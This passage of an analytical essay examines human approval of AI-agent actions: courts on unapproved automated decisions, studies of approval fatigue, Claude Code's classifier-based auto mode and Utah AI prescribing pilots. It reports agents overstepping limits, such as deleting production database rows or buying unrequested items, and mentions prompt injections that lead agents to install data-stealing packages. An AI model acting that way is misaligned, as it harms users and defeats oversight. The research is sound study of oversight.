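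The courts decided only which claims could go ahead, so these rulings do not establish that either insurer broke its promise. But they show that a human decision can matter legally without any special law about AI. The members had a promise to rely on, while the seller in Order B does not, because the company's rule about its manager is not in their contract.

If the members win, the remedy may also differ from what supporters of this view expect. A court could award damages for the broken promise or send a claim back for a clinician to decide properly, and the clinician could still deny it.

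### What happens to the decision

In one of the Uber cases, the court did overturn the decision itself. In April 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber's dismissals of several drivers breached article 22 and should be nullified, and it ordered Uber to reinstate them, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). This is the best European example for the view, but it is a weak precedent because nobody argued Uber's side. According to IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says*, Uber replied that the court had given a default judgment in its absence.

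In the 2023 appeals, the drivers won access to their personal data. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court ordered Uber to provide it within one month or pay a penalty. Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

Regulators mostly punish the organisation. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for failing to inform drivers properly about automated decisions. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, describes accounts that software had deactivated for suspected fraud or low ratings without human intervention. The conduct ran from 2018 to 2022 and has since stopped. Uber is appealing and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling,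 *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The fine goes to the state and does not in itself restore a driver's account or lost earnings.

The table separates the effect on the decision from the effect on the organisation.

| Rule or case | Effect on the decision | Effect on the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| *Pintarich* (Federal Court of Australia) | No decision existed | None; the tax office could still claim interest |
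| Article 22, SCHUFA (CJEU) | Scoring unlawful unless an exception applies; no ruling on the refused loan | Must meet an exception and provide safeguards |
| Uber, 2021 (UK Human Rights Blog) | Nullified | Had to reinstate the drivers |
| Uber, 2023 (BDK Advokati; WageIndicator) | Breach of article 22 for three of four drivers | Had to disclose data, with penalties for delay |
| Uber, 2026 (CNIL) | A fine does not itself undo it | Fine of €824,990,000, under appeal |
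| UK Act of 2025 | Usually allowed, but open to human reconsideration | Must provide safeguards |
| AI Act, article 14(5) | No rule on validity | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| *Lokken* and *Kisting-Leung* | Not yet decided in these rulings | Possible liability for the broken promise |

Most of these rules restrict what an organisation is permitted to do but do not settle whether it has the power to do it. Only *Pintarich* treats a human conclusion as necessary for a decision to exist.

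Supporters of the view can reply that the lack of a stated consequence in the GDPR does not make a decision valid, because national law may supply one. Under article 3:40 of the Dutch Civil Code, for instance, a legal act that breaches a mandatory statute is generally void, but only voidable if the statute protects just one of the parties. The statute's purpose can change either result. A court could therefore annul a dismissal for breaching a rule that does not itself provide for annulment.

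Where the rule exists to protect the person affected, it seems better to treat a decision that breaks it as voidable rather than void. Suppose a bank's software approves a loan without the human review that article 22 requires, and the borrower uses the money to buy a house. If the approval were void, the rule would harm the person it was meant to protect and let the bank withdraw from a deal it regretted, much as the tax office did in *Pintarich*. If only the borrower can challenge the approval, the bank gains nothing from skipping the review. Regulators can still fine the bank while leaving the loan in force.

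This gives the purchasing company little help on Order B. No statute requires its manager to approve a $3,000 order, and article 22 covers only decisions about individuals. The same is true of Order A, even if nobody with the power to lift the cap ever considered it. But if the company also used its agent to rate freelance couriers and end the contracts of those who scored too low, a courier in the EU could object that no person had made the decision. An approval that a manager gave without reading the request would be a poor defence.

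## The view that approvals have become a formality in practice

Critics of human oversight expect most approvals to be of that kind. They think the manager who gets the request for Order B will see a familiar supplier and a plausible amount, and click "approve" between two other tasks. The approval step then delays the order and creates a record that lets the company blame the manager later, but nobody has considered whether the company should buy the goods.

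This view is about how people behave, so it can be tested empirically. Most of the evidence comes from software developers, because their coding agents can request permission dozens or hundreds of times a day.

### The older criticism

The criticism is older than AI agents. When governments began using algorithms in decisions, many policymakers responded to the risks by requiring a human to oversee the results. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness, surveyed 40 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He found that they were based on the assumption that people could oversee algorithms, although the evidence suggested that people could not do what the policies required. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quoted him still making this argument about reviewers with many cases and a tight schedule.

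Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, criticise the reasoning behind such rules. They argue that policymakers fall into the "MABA-MABA trap" when they see an algorithm do something badly and respond by adding a person to the process. The name comes from the lists engineers used to make of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". A person may be better than software at spotting one strange request, but much worse at spotting it after two hundred ordinary ones.

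Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows repeated requests for approval. Security researchers had already found that people notice computer warnings less the more often they see them.

### What Anthropic measured

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, an AI model called a classifier judges whether the agent's riskier actions are acceptable instead. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's evidence for the change.

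Users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of one ordinary permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

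The testers stopped the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the commands that came early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. The testers would therefore have added little as a second check. They caught about 5% of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so using both checks would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

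The company then looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session on how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had done serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%.

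### What these figures can show

An approval rate of 97% does not prove that users are inattentive, because most requests are safe. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and a careful expert would refuse 30 of them. A reviewer who refuses exactly those 30 and a reviewer who refuses 30 at random both have an approval rate of 97%, but the second will stop only about one of the bad requests. Researchers can tell the two reviewers apart only if they know which requests are bad, so the planted command is much better evidence than the approval rate.

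The 39% rejection rate for plans has a similar weakness. A plan contains many choices, and a developer may reject the plan because they prefer a different design, without having checked it for danger. Still, the figure shows that people who approve nearly every command do reject proposals when the question interests them.

The experiment may not reflect how developers behave in their own projects. The testers had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which probably made them more careful than usual. The decline during a session is consistent with approval fatigue, but testers who had answered 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest, for instance by working faster. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these factors to explain easily. But a manager who approves three purchases a week is in a different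 position from a tester answering the fiftieth prompt of a session, and may well do better than 13.6%.

The comparison of real sessions is weaker because flagged sessions are not a random sample. Two equally safe modes could show different rates of harm among flagged sessions. For example, each mode might have 100,000 sessions, with serious harm in 24 of them. If the safety pipeline flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, harm would appear in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for work on production systems, where mistakes do the most damage. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

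Anthropic also sells the product and published these figures to justify a new default, so studies by other researchers matter.

### Studies by other researchers

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. One careful reader called the work exhausting. But 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Many therefore seem to save their attention for the requests that worry them.

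For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were almost as likely to do this (61%) as the rest (67%), and the gap could be due to chance.

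Developers who knew about the dangers were not more careful either. Wu and colleagues report that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own habits, and people are more likely to overstate their care than to understate it.

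Even an attentive user sometimes cannot tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about AI agents and computer files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request gave the user too little information to judge it. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains, which the request does not show.

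The best evidence against the critics is an experiment with people who do not work in software. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 participants supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

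That is more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped the dangerous command. Yan's participants had good reason to keep reading, because they saw only 18 requests, all in plain language, and should have refused more than a third of them. Some of the approvals may also have been deliberate. Of the participants who approved every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few people would mind.

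Supervision also helped in a study of websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes and hidden information. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, found that when participants supervised an agent, they were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks. They often stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, even if they had not noticed the trick. When the agent asked for confirmation, for instance before placing an order, they almost always checked what it had done. But they tended to look only at what the agent had selected, and several never saw the other products on the page.

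The critics are therefore right about frequent, technical requests that are nearly always harmless, but they have much less evidence about rare requests that a person can understand and has reason to care about. Whether Order B gets a real review probably depends on how many other requests the manager receives that day.

### Asking less often

One remedy is to send people fewer requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and uses a model of a reviewer who tires to show that sending more requests can make an agent less safe. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 10 of an agent's 200 actions are dangerous. If the reviewer sees all 200 and notices a tenth of the dangerous ones, the reviewer stops one. If software sends only the 20 most suspicious actions, including 8 of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer has time to notice half of those 8, the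 reviewer stops four.

The remedy works only if people use the time they save to read more carefully. In Yan's experiment, a model let 8 of the 18 actions through for a second group and sent participants the other 10, including all 7 that went too far. They blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions and did no better than the group that saw all 18 requests. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment does not refute the fatigue model, but it shows that a shorter list does not by itself improve decisions.

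A third group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day. They approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, and blocked only about 40% of excessive actions overall. A company that sets every doubtful category to "ask" is likewise only postponing the decision, though it may feel that it has imposed a limit.

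### Asking about whole plans

Anthropic's users rejected plans far more often than single commands, which suggests asking people to approve plans instead. A plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve, which is easier to judge than a line of code. The purchasing company's manager could approve a month's list of supplies instead of forty separate orders.

Plans can also mislead. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, had 248 people use an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan, and some could correct its steps as it worked. Editing fixed some bad plans but damaged some good ones. It also did not help people judge when to trust the assistant, probably because even the faulty plans looked clear and logical. In a task that involved choosing an itinerary, participants who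 could correct the steps succeeded about 23% of the time, compared with 6% when the assistant worked alone from its own plan. The study's assistant is now old, and better models make fewer bad plans, but their remaining mistakes may be just as hard to see.

An agent may also depart from the plan after a person has approved it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews from 2025, reports that developers rarely watched their agents work and often treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. A manager who approves a list of supplies has little control unless software also checks each order against the list.

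*When Should Users Check?* (2025) proposes checkpoints within a task as a compromise. Its model compares the time each check takes with the time a person would lose by finding a mistake only at the end and redoing the work. An agent that rarely makes mistakes therefore needs fewer checkpoints. But a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to reverse, so the calculation must include more than time.

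### Keeping people for acts that are hard to undo

Companies can instead reserve approvals for actions that would do lasting damage. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes some Anthropic customers who already do this. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto goes back to checking each step by hand when Claude Code works on live systems. A manager at Garner Health does not let the classifier approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers as success stories, so their praise is weaker evidence than their caution.

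This remedy fits the evidence well, since people in several of the studies paid closer attention to deletions, purchases and requests for more access. But someone has to sort the acts in advance, and the amount of money involved is a crude guide. A $3,000 order that the supplier will take back is easier to undo than a $200 order for engraved plaques. The purchasing company might therefore have the agent ask the manager about new suppliers and goods it cannot return, but let it reorder toner without asking.

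For easily reversed acts, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This makes some use of the delay that critics complain about, but it protects only people who are watching. An hour's delay before Order B goes out is useless if nobody looks at the order.

More informative approval requests would help with any of these remedies. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. Careful developers may simply do both, but the result also suggests that people review more closely when they have something specific to examine. A manager who sees only "$3,000, office supplies" has little to judge, but the request could also show the last price paid, the quantity still in stock and the supplier's return policy.

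### Letting software decide

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most human approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it worked at launch. Claude Code could read files and edit those within the project without being checked by a classifier. For most other actions, the classifier first made a quick yes-or-no decision that leaned towards blocking. If it flagged an action, it reasoned more carefully before deciding.

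The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into approving an action. When the classifier blocked an action, the agent received the reason and looked for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software referred the decision to a person.

In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier misjudged what the user had agreed to. The company conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checked every action. The August experiment doesn't support the switch for these users, though it does for the average user.

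A small error rate can still produce many needless blocks. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. A classifier that catches 89% of the dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of the harmless ones would stop about 9 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. A person who catches 13.6% of the dangerous actions would stop one or two. The needless blocks matter little if the agent can find another way to finish the job, but they would matter more when a purchasing agent has to place an urgent order for a pump.

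Anthropic reports that the classifier missed 12% of the attacks devised by Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, and 7% after improvements. In another outside firm's test, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode.

The software developer Simon Willison thinks a classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) gives the example of instructions that tell an agent to install a harmless-looking package, which then steals data. He does not see how a classifier could catch that, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. This is similar to the engineers' case for enforced limits, which do not depend on a person or machine recognising a bad request.

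Users also lose some control when a model approves actions for them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems, finds that commercial agents tend to offer AI checks as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users cannot always control these checks. It calls for more transparency and accountability.

Auto mode is nevertheless replacing manual approval quickly. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Scripted sessions and the configuration for work covered by HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still started in manual mode.

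### Whether a classifier's approval is a human approval

Anthropic describes the classifier as "a substitute for a human approver", and the law will generally not count it as a human approver. If one program proposes to close a driver's account and another program approves, the company has not provided the human intervention that European data protection law can require. Nor would a classifier satisfy the EU rule that two people must confirm a biometric match, or an insurer's promise to its members that a physician will decide. A more accurate classifier would not change this, because the rules and the promise require a person.

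A company might reply that every approval ultimately comes from a human, because a person switched the classifier on and chose what it should block. This is true in the sense that the person authorised a class of actions in advance without considering any particular one, as someone does by setting a rule that allows all orders below $1,000. That is enough where the law or a company's policy accepts approval in advance, but not where a person must consider the individual case. If switching a system on met that requirement, every automated system would meet it, because somebody switches each one on.

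Where the law demands meaningful human involvement, a manager who approves requests without reading them may fail the test, just as the classifier does. Replacing that manager with a classifier could improve the decisions without bringing the company closer to compliance. The company would still need a person with the time and authority to consider the case.

The purchasing company has more freedom because it sets its own approval rule. A classifier does not satisfy a policy that orders above $1,000 need "a manager's approval", but the company can change the policy to let software clear them. A software check that sometimes makes mistakes would then replace the approval step for those orders.

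Its records should then show who or what cleared each order. If the system marks Order B "approved" when only a classifier has checked it, an auditor may wrongly conclude that the manager agreed to it.

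## How to tell an approval that decides validity from one that only sets timing

People disagree about the status of Order B if nobody approved it. Those who think a human must make the decision would say the company has not bought anything yet. Lawyers on the seller's side would say it bought the goods a few hours before its manager reviewed the request. Both sides can cite the purchasing policy, because "orders above $1,000 need a manager's approval" leaves open what happens to an order that doesn't get it.

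Courts have long had to distinguish requirements in contracts and statutes that decide whether an act has legal effect from those that only govern when people should act. An act that breaches a timing requirement still stands.

### Conditions and promises in a contract

A condition precedent is an event that must happen before a duty is due or an act takes effect. Suppose a company hires a carpenter to build shelves for $20,000, and the contract mentions a safety certificate. If the certificate is a condition of payment, the company owes nothing until the carpenter provides it. If the carpenter only promised to get one, the company owes the $20,000 minus the cost of the missing certificate, perhaps $400 for an inspection.

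Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), the American Law Institute's collection of American contract rules, the failure of a condition is not in itself a breach, but the duty that depends on it never falls due. If a party promised to bring the condition about, the failure is also a breach by that party.

A condition needs no particular words, although "if", "provided that" and "unless and until" usually point to one. When the wording is unclear, courts prefer the reading that avoids forfeiture, which here means losing the payment for work already done. This preference does not help a party who controlled the event or accepted the risk that it would not happen. But if it is unclear whether that party promised the event or made it a condition, courts prefer to treat it as a promise. The carpenter, who controls whether the inspector comes, would therefore probably be paid, minus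 the $400.

One of the Institute's illustrations shows how far courts will go to avoid forfeiture. A main contractor agrees to pay a plumbing subcontractor $100,000, with no part due until five days after the building's owner has paid the main contractor. The plumber finishes the work, and the owner becomes insolvent. The main contractor must still pay after a reasonable time, because the Institute reads the clause as setting the date of payment, even though it looks like a condition that can no longer be met. The main contractor therefore bears the risk that the owner cannot pay.

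Clear wording can override these preferences. Even then, a court may excuse a condition if its failure would cause a disproportionate forfeiture, unless the condition was a material part of the bargain. If the condition is that one party be satisfied with the work, courts ask, where practicable, whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. This prevents the company from escaping a bad bargain by falsely claiming to be dissatisfied with good shelves.

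An approval can also be required before any contract exists. If a buyer writes that its order is "subject to board approval", a court may find that neither side is bound until the board agrees. Or it may find that a contract already exists but performance depends on the board's approval. In that case, neither side is free to withdraw, and the buyer may have to put the matter to the board in good faith.

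Sometimes a statute requires the missing approval. Australian Contract Law's *Fitzgerald v FJ Leonhardt Pty Ltd* describes a landowner who hired a licensed driller to sink bores without getting the permits that an owner needed. The owner then tried to avoid paying by arguing that the contract was illegal. Australia's highest court held that the statute penalised the owner's failure to get a permit but did not prohibit the contract, so the driller could claim the price. The purchasing company would be doing roughly the same as the owner if it refused to pay for Order B because of an approval that it should have obtained.

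### Why courts stopped relying on labels

Judges in England and Australia used to call a statutory requirement "mandatory" if breaching it made an act invalid, and "directory" if it did not. Four judges of Australia's highest court abandoned these labels in *Project Blue Sky v Australian Broadcasting Authority* (McHugh, Gummow and colleagues, 1998). The broadcasting regulator had ordered commercial television channels to fill at least half their time between 6 a.m. and midnight with Australian programmes. The regulator's statute required it to act consistently with Australia's international agreements, one of which promised equal treatment for New Zealand's programmes, so New Zealand film companies asked the courts to strike down the quota.

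The judges held that the regulator had broken the statute but that the quota was still valid. They reasoned that a court can call a requirement mandatory only after deciding that a breach invalidates the act, so the label can't be used to decide validity. They asked instead whether the legislature had meant an act in breach to be invalid. The answer depends on the statute's language, its subject and purpose, and what would happen to people if every such act were void.

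The regulator already had the power to make programme standards, and the rule about agreements governed how it used that power. The rule was also vague, because Australia was party to about 900 treaties, many of them loosely worded. Finally, outsiders could not easily check whether the regulator had complied. The regulator also issued broadcasting licences, and a channel could hardly find out whether the regulator had followed every treaty and every government policy, some of which could go unpublished. The judges declared the quota unlawful and added that, in a suitable case, a person affected could get an injunction against further action based on it.

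The UK's highest court took a similar approach in *R v Soneji* (2005). A lower court had made confiscation orders against two offenders more than six months after their convictions, later than the statute allowed. According to the Law Gazette, the highest court ruled that missing the limit did not remove the lower court's duty to consider confiscation. Lord Rodger compared the limit to a curfew for a young daughter, who must still come home even if she is late.

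The U.S. Supreme Court reached the same result in *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal* (2003). Congress had told the Commissioner of Social Security to assign retired miners, before 1 October 1993, to coal companies that would pay for their health benefits. The Commissioner assigned thousands of them late, and the companies argued that the power had expired. The majority upheld the late assignments. Congress had not specified a consequence for lateness, and the majority thought Congress had set the date to hurry the Commissioner, not to release companies from paying and pass the cost to others. Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought Congress had granted the power only until that date.

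A missed formality can still invalidate a legal proceeding. In *R v Clarke and McDaid* (2008), a court official had not signed the document setting out the charges. According to the LCCSA, an association of London criminal lawyers, the UK's highest court treated the trial as void and quashed the convictions. Parliament removed the signature requirement the following year, which suggests it did not think a missing signature should invalidate a trial.

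### Two British cases about blocks of flats

British law lets the long leaseholders in a block of flats take over its management through a company they set up. The company must first give various people notice, and some landlords have used gaps in these notices to resist the takeover.

In the UK Supreme Court's *A1 Properties (Sunderland) Ltd v Tudor Studios RTM Company Ltd* (2024), a leaseholders' company taking over the management of a block of student studios notified the freeholder and the existing managers but not the landlord of the communal areas. The court asked what purpose the notice served and whether its absence had harmed anyone. The notice gave landlords a chance to object, so failing to notify one of them made the transfer voidable, not void. A landlord who missed that chance could have the transfer set aside unless a tribunal had already approved it. Here a tribunal had approved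 it after letting the landlord join the case and raise all its objections, so the transfer stood.

The second case looked harder for the leaseholders because the statute was stricter. Under it, a claim notice "may not be given unless" every eligible leaseholder has been invited to join the company at least 14 days before. The company for a London block of 20 flats failed to invite one eligible leaseholder, Ms O'Connor. It gave its claim notice on 21 January 2022, and she joined anyway five days later. The freeholder argued that the notice was void, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

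Briggs (2026), in *Avon Freeholds Limited v Cresta Court E RTM Company Limited*, reversed that decision with the agreement of four other Supreme Court judges. He read the provision as a rule about when to give the notice. The statute set no penalty for giving it too early, and he found it inconceivable that Parliament wanted a claim to fail because a company had waited 13 days instead of 14. Ms O'Connor could not have blocked the claim even if she had been invited, so the failure to invite her did not harm the freeholder. Someone in her position could ask a tribunal to order the company to comply.

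Briggs also noticed that treating the notice as void would be self-defeating. Only a person who has received a claim notice can object to the claim, and without an objection the tribunal has no case to decide. If the notice had never existed in law, the freeholder could not have objected to the claim.

He had to reject an earlier remark of his to reach this result. In the 2024 case, he and another judge had said in passing that without the invitations "no valid claim notice can be given to anyone". A senior judge read the same sentence both ways within two years, so a company should not expect the words "may not" and "unless" to make the meaning of its own purchasing rule clear.

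The British test depends on the harm done in each case, so the same missed step may invalidate a decision in one dispute but not in another. That is fair to the people involved but gives little help to an engineer who must decide today whether to send an order. The Australian test seems more predictable because it depends on the statute as a whole, yet McHugh and colleagues admitted that the answer often rests on a contestable judgement. Justice Perram goes further in the Federal Court of Australia's *Project Blue Sky*, a 2012 critique, calling it a fiction that every statute contains a yes or no answer about invalidity. He seems right, and most company policies must be even less likely to contain one, since the people who write them seldom think about breaches.

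### What to ask about an approval step

These cases concern statutes and contracts, and a company's purchasing policy is neither. But the same considerations can help a court, auditor or software team work out what an approval step is for.

If the text deals with breaches, it should be considered first. An express rule that unapproved orders have no effect is much stronger evidence that approval decides validity than "must" or "may not". If the text provides a different consequence, such as a fine, that is some evidence that the act stands. The two-person rule in article 14 of the EU's AI Act uses "unless" but doesn't settle validity, so the same argument can be made about it as about the leaseholders' notice.

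It also matters whether the approver can refuse. Ms O'Connor's invitation gave her information and a chance to join the claim, but no way to stop it. If a manager can reject an order, an agent that sends it without her answer takes that decision away from her. But if the policy only requires the agent to "inform the manager", she has nothing to decide and the order doesn't depend on her.

Courts are also reluctant to let one person profit from a step that protects someone else. The Supreme Court called such a profit a windfall in 2024. The approval rule for Order B protects the company's budget, so if the price of the goods doubled the next day, the seller could not use the company manager's missing approval as a reason to cancel.

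The person a step protects can usually waive it. A house buyer whose purchase depends on getting a mortgage can waive that condition and pay cash. The purchasing company can likewise drop its own approval rule, but the agent cannot drop it on the company's behalf, and neither can the manager unless the company has given her that power. A physician's review of a prescription protects the patient, so the software company that wrote the prescription cannot waive the review to save time.

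Whether an act can be undone is the most awkward consideration. A company has strong reason to make approval a strict precondition for payments it cannot recover or goods it cannot return. But once an irreversible act has taken place, a court is less willing to declare it void, because other people have relied on it. McHugh and colleagues had this concern about licence holders, and Briggs had it about the large sums that change hands when the management of a block is transferred. A deployer should therefore not rely on a court to undo an act that its software could have held back.

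### Writing the consequence into the contract

Businesses that regularly deal with each other can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing on the consequence in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers wording for this. The terms are being drafted for the European Law Institute, a body of lawyers that proposes model rules, in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The version of 28 May is a working draft that the Institute has not adopted, and the project is due to end in March 2027 (European Law Institute, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*). The European Commission has its own expert group on AI contracting, which was due to start work in July 2026 and will help to draft model terms.

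In the draft, the parties first define which automated systems are "eligible", for instance by listing them in an annex. They then choose what happens if one side uses a system that isn't eligible. Suppose the purchasing company's contract with its seller lists one agent, and the company replaces it with a newer one that orders $3,000 of paper.

- Under option A, the contract does not cover the order. This doesn't make the order void. The ordinary law of the country decides its effect, as if the two businesses had no agreement about automated orders.
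- Under option B, the company has broken the contract, and the seller has the usual remedies for a breach. The option does not specify whether the order itself binds the company.
- Under option C, the order binds the company, which must also compensate the seller for any loss caused by the use of the wrong system. The parties can add that the company may not then escape the order by calling it unexpected.

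Option C gives the seller the most certainty. Option A sounds the strictest but could leave the businesses in the same dispute they would have had without a contract. The options were designed for unlisted systems, but the parties could adapt them to missing approvals. For example, they could agree that an order above $1,000 without a manager's code binds the company and requires it to cover the seller's losses.

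Other terms in the draft could make the $5,000 cap a limit that the seller has accepted. They would require each business to set its system's parameters to match those in the contract. One definition of an "unexpected outcome" is an action that departs from the parameters a user has set in accordance with the contract, and Order A would fit that definition. The parties could then agree that such an action does not bind the user.

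A company with that right might wait to see whether prices rose before using it. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner address this in some of their options by requiring prompt notice from a company that does not want to be bound. Under the strictest option, a company that stays silent or delays is bound. A seller should prefer that option because another also lets the company choose to keep the order, and the draft does not specify what happens if the company gives no notice of either choice.

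Approvals need more care than caps under these terms. The parties would agree not to challenge an order "solely" because no authorised human supervised the system. If the contract also required a manager's approval above $1,000, the company would argue that Order B broke that requirement. The seller would reply that the company was objecting only to the lack of human supervision, which it had agreed not to do. The company has the better argument, because the draft allows challenges based on other terms of the contract and UNCITRAL's Guide leaves room for a contract to require human involvement. One more sentence in the contract, stating the effect of an unapproved order, would avoid this dispute.

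A contract of this kind binds only the businesses that sign it, and its drafters acknowledge that it cannot override the law on when a contract is valid.

### Gates, delays and later review

A simple way to classify an approval step is to ask what happens if the manager never replies. The software will have some default outcome, even if nobody has thought about it. With a gate, the order never goes out. With a delay, it goes out after a set time unless somebody stops it. With later review, it has already gone out, and the manager can only correct the mistake or prevent the next one.

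If nobody responds, a gate therefore blocks the order, while a delay releases it when the time runs out. Companies can easily choose the wrong one. If the policy makes approval a precondition but the software releases every order after two hours, orders will go out without approval whenever the manager is on holiday. If the policy only requires informing the manager but the software uses a gate, toner orders will pile up even though nobody objects to them.

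A medical pilot in Utah moves from requiring approval before a prescription is issued to reviewing prescriptions afterwards. Since 5 October 2026, an app from Nolla Health has prescribed acne treatments to adults in the state after scanning their faces and asking about their medical history. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) explains that Utah waived its rule that only a licensed person may prescribe. The app can choose from eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

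For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 400, the software sends the prescription and a physician reviews it later. After that, physicians check only a sample. Reports differ on how often the later reviews happen. HealthDay describes weekly reviews in the second stage and a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions in the third, while 890 KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third.

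The same medical review therefore affects the 50th patient and the 300th differently. The 50th patient gets no cream until a physician agrees. The 300th may have used it for several days before a physician sees the file, so the physician can change the treatment but is too late to stop the prescription from being issued. Nolla must also report harmful reactions to the state within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. This is a duty to give notice, and a late report would not affect the prescription.

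Utah uses the first stage partly to find out whether it can do without advance approval. In a related pilot, the company Legion uses AI to renew certain psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to review Legion's first 250 requests before any go to a pharmacy, and their rate of agreement with the software must exceed 98%. Physicians review the next 1,000 requests after they have been sent, with a target above 99%, before monthly sampling begins. A purchasing company could copy this by having its manager approve the first hundred orders and counting how many she rejects.

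High agreement is useful evidence only if the physicians actually judge each case. In another Utah pilot, run by Doctronic, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the software recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. They disagreed with the rest, so they were evidently not approving everything by default. But the physicians worked for Doctronic, which also supplied the data, and the sample was small.

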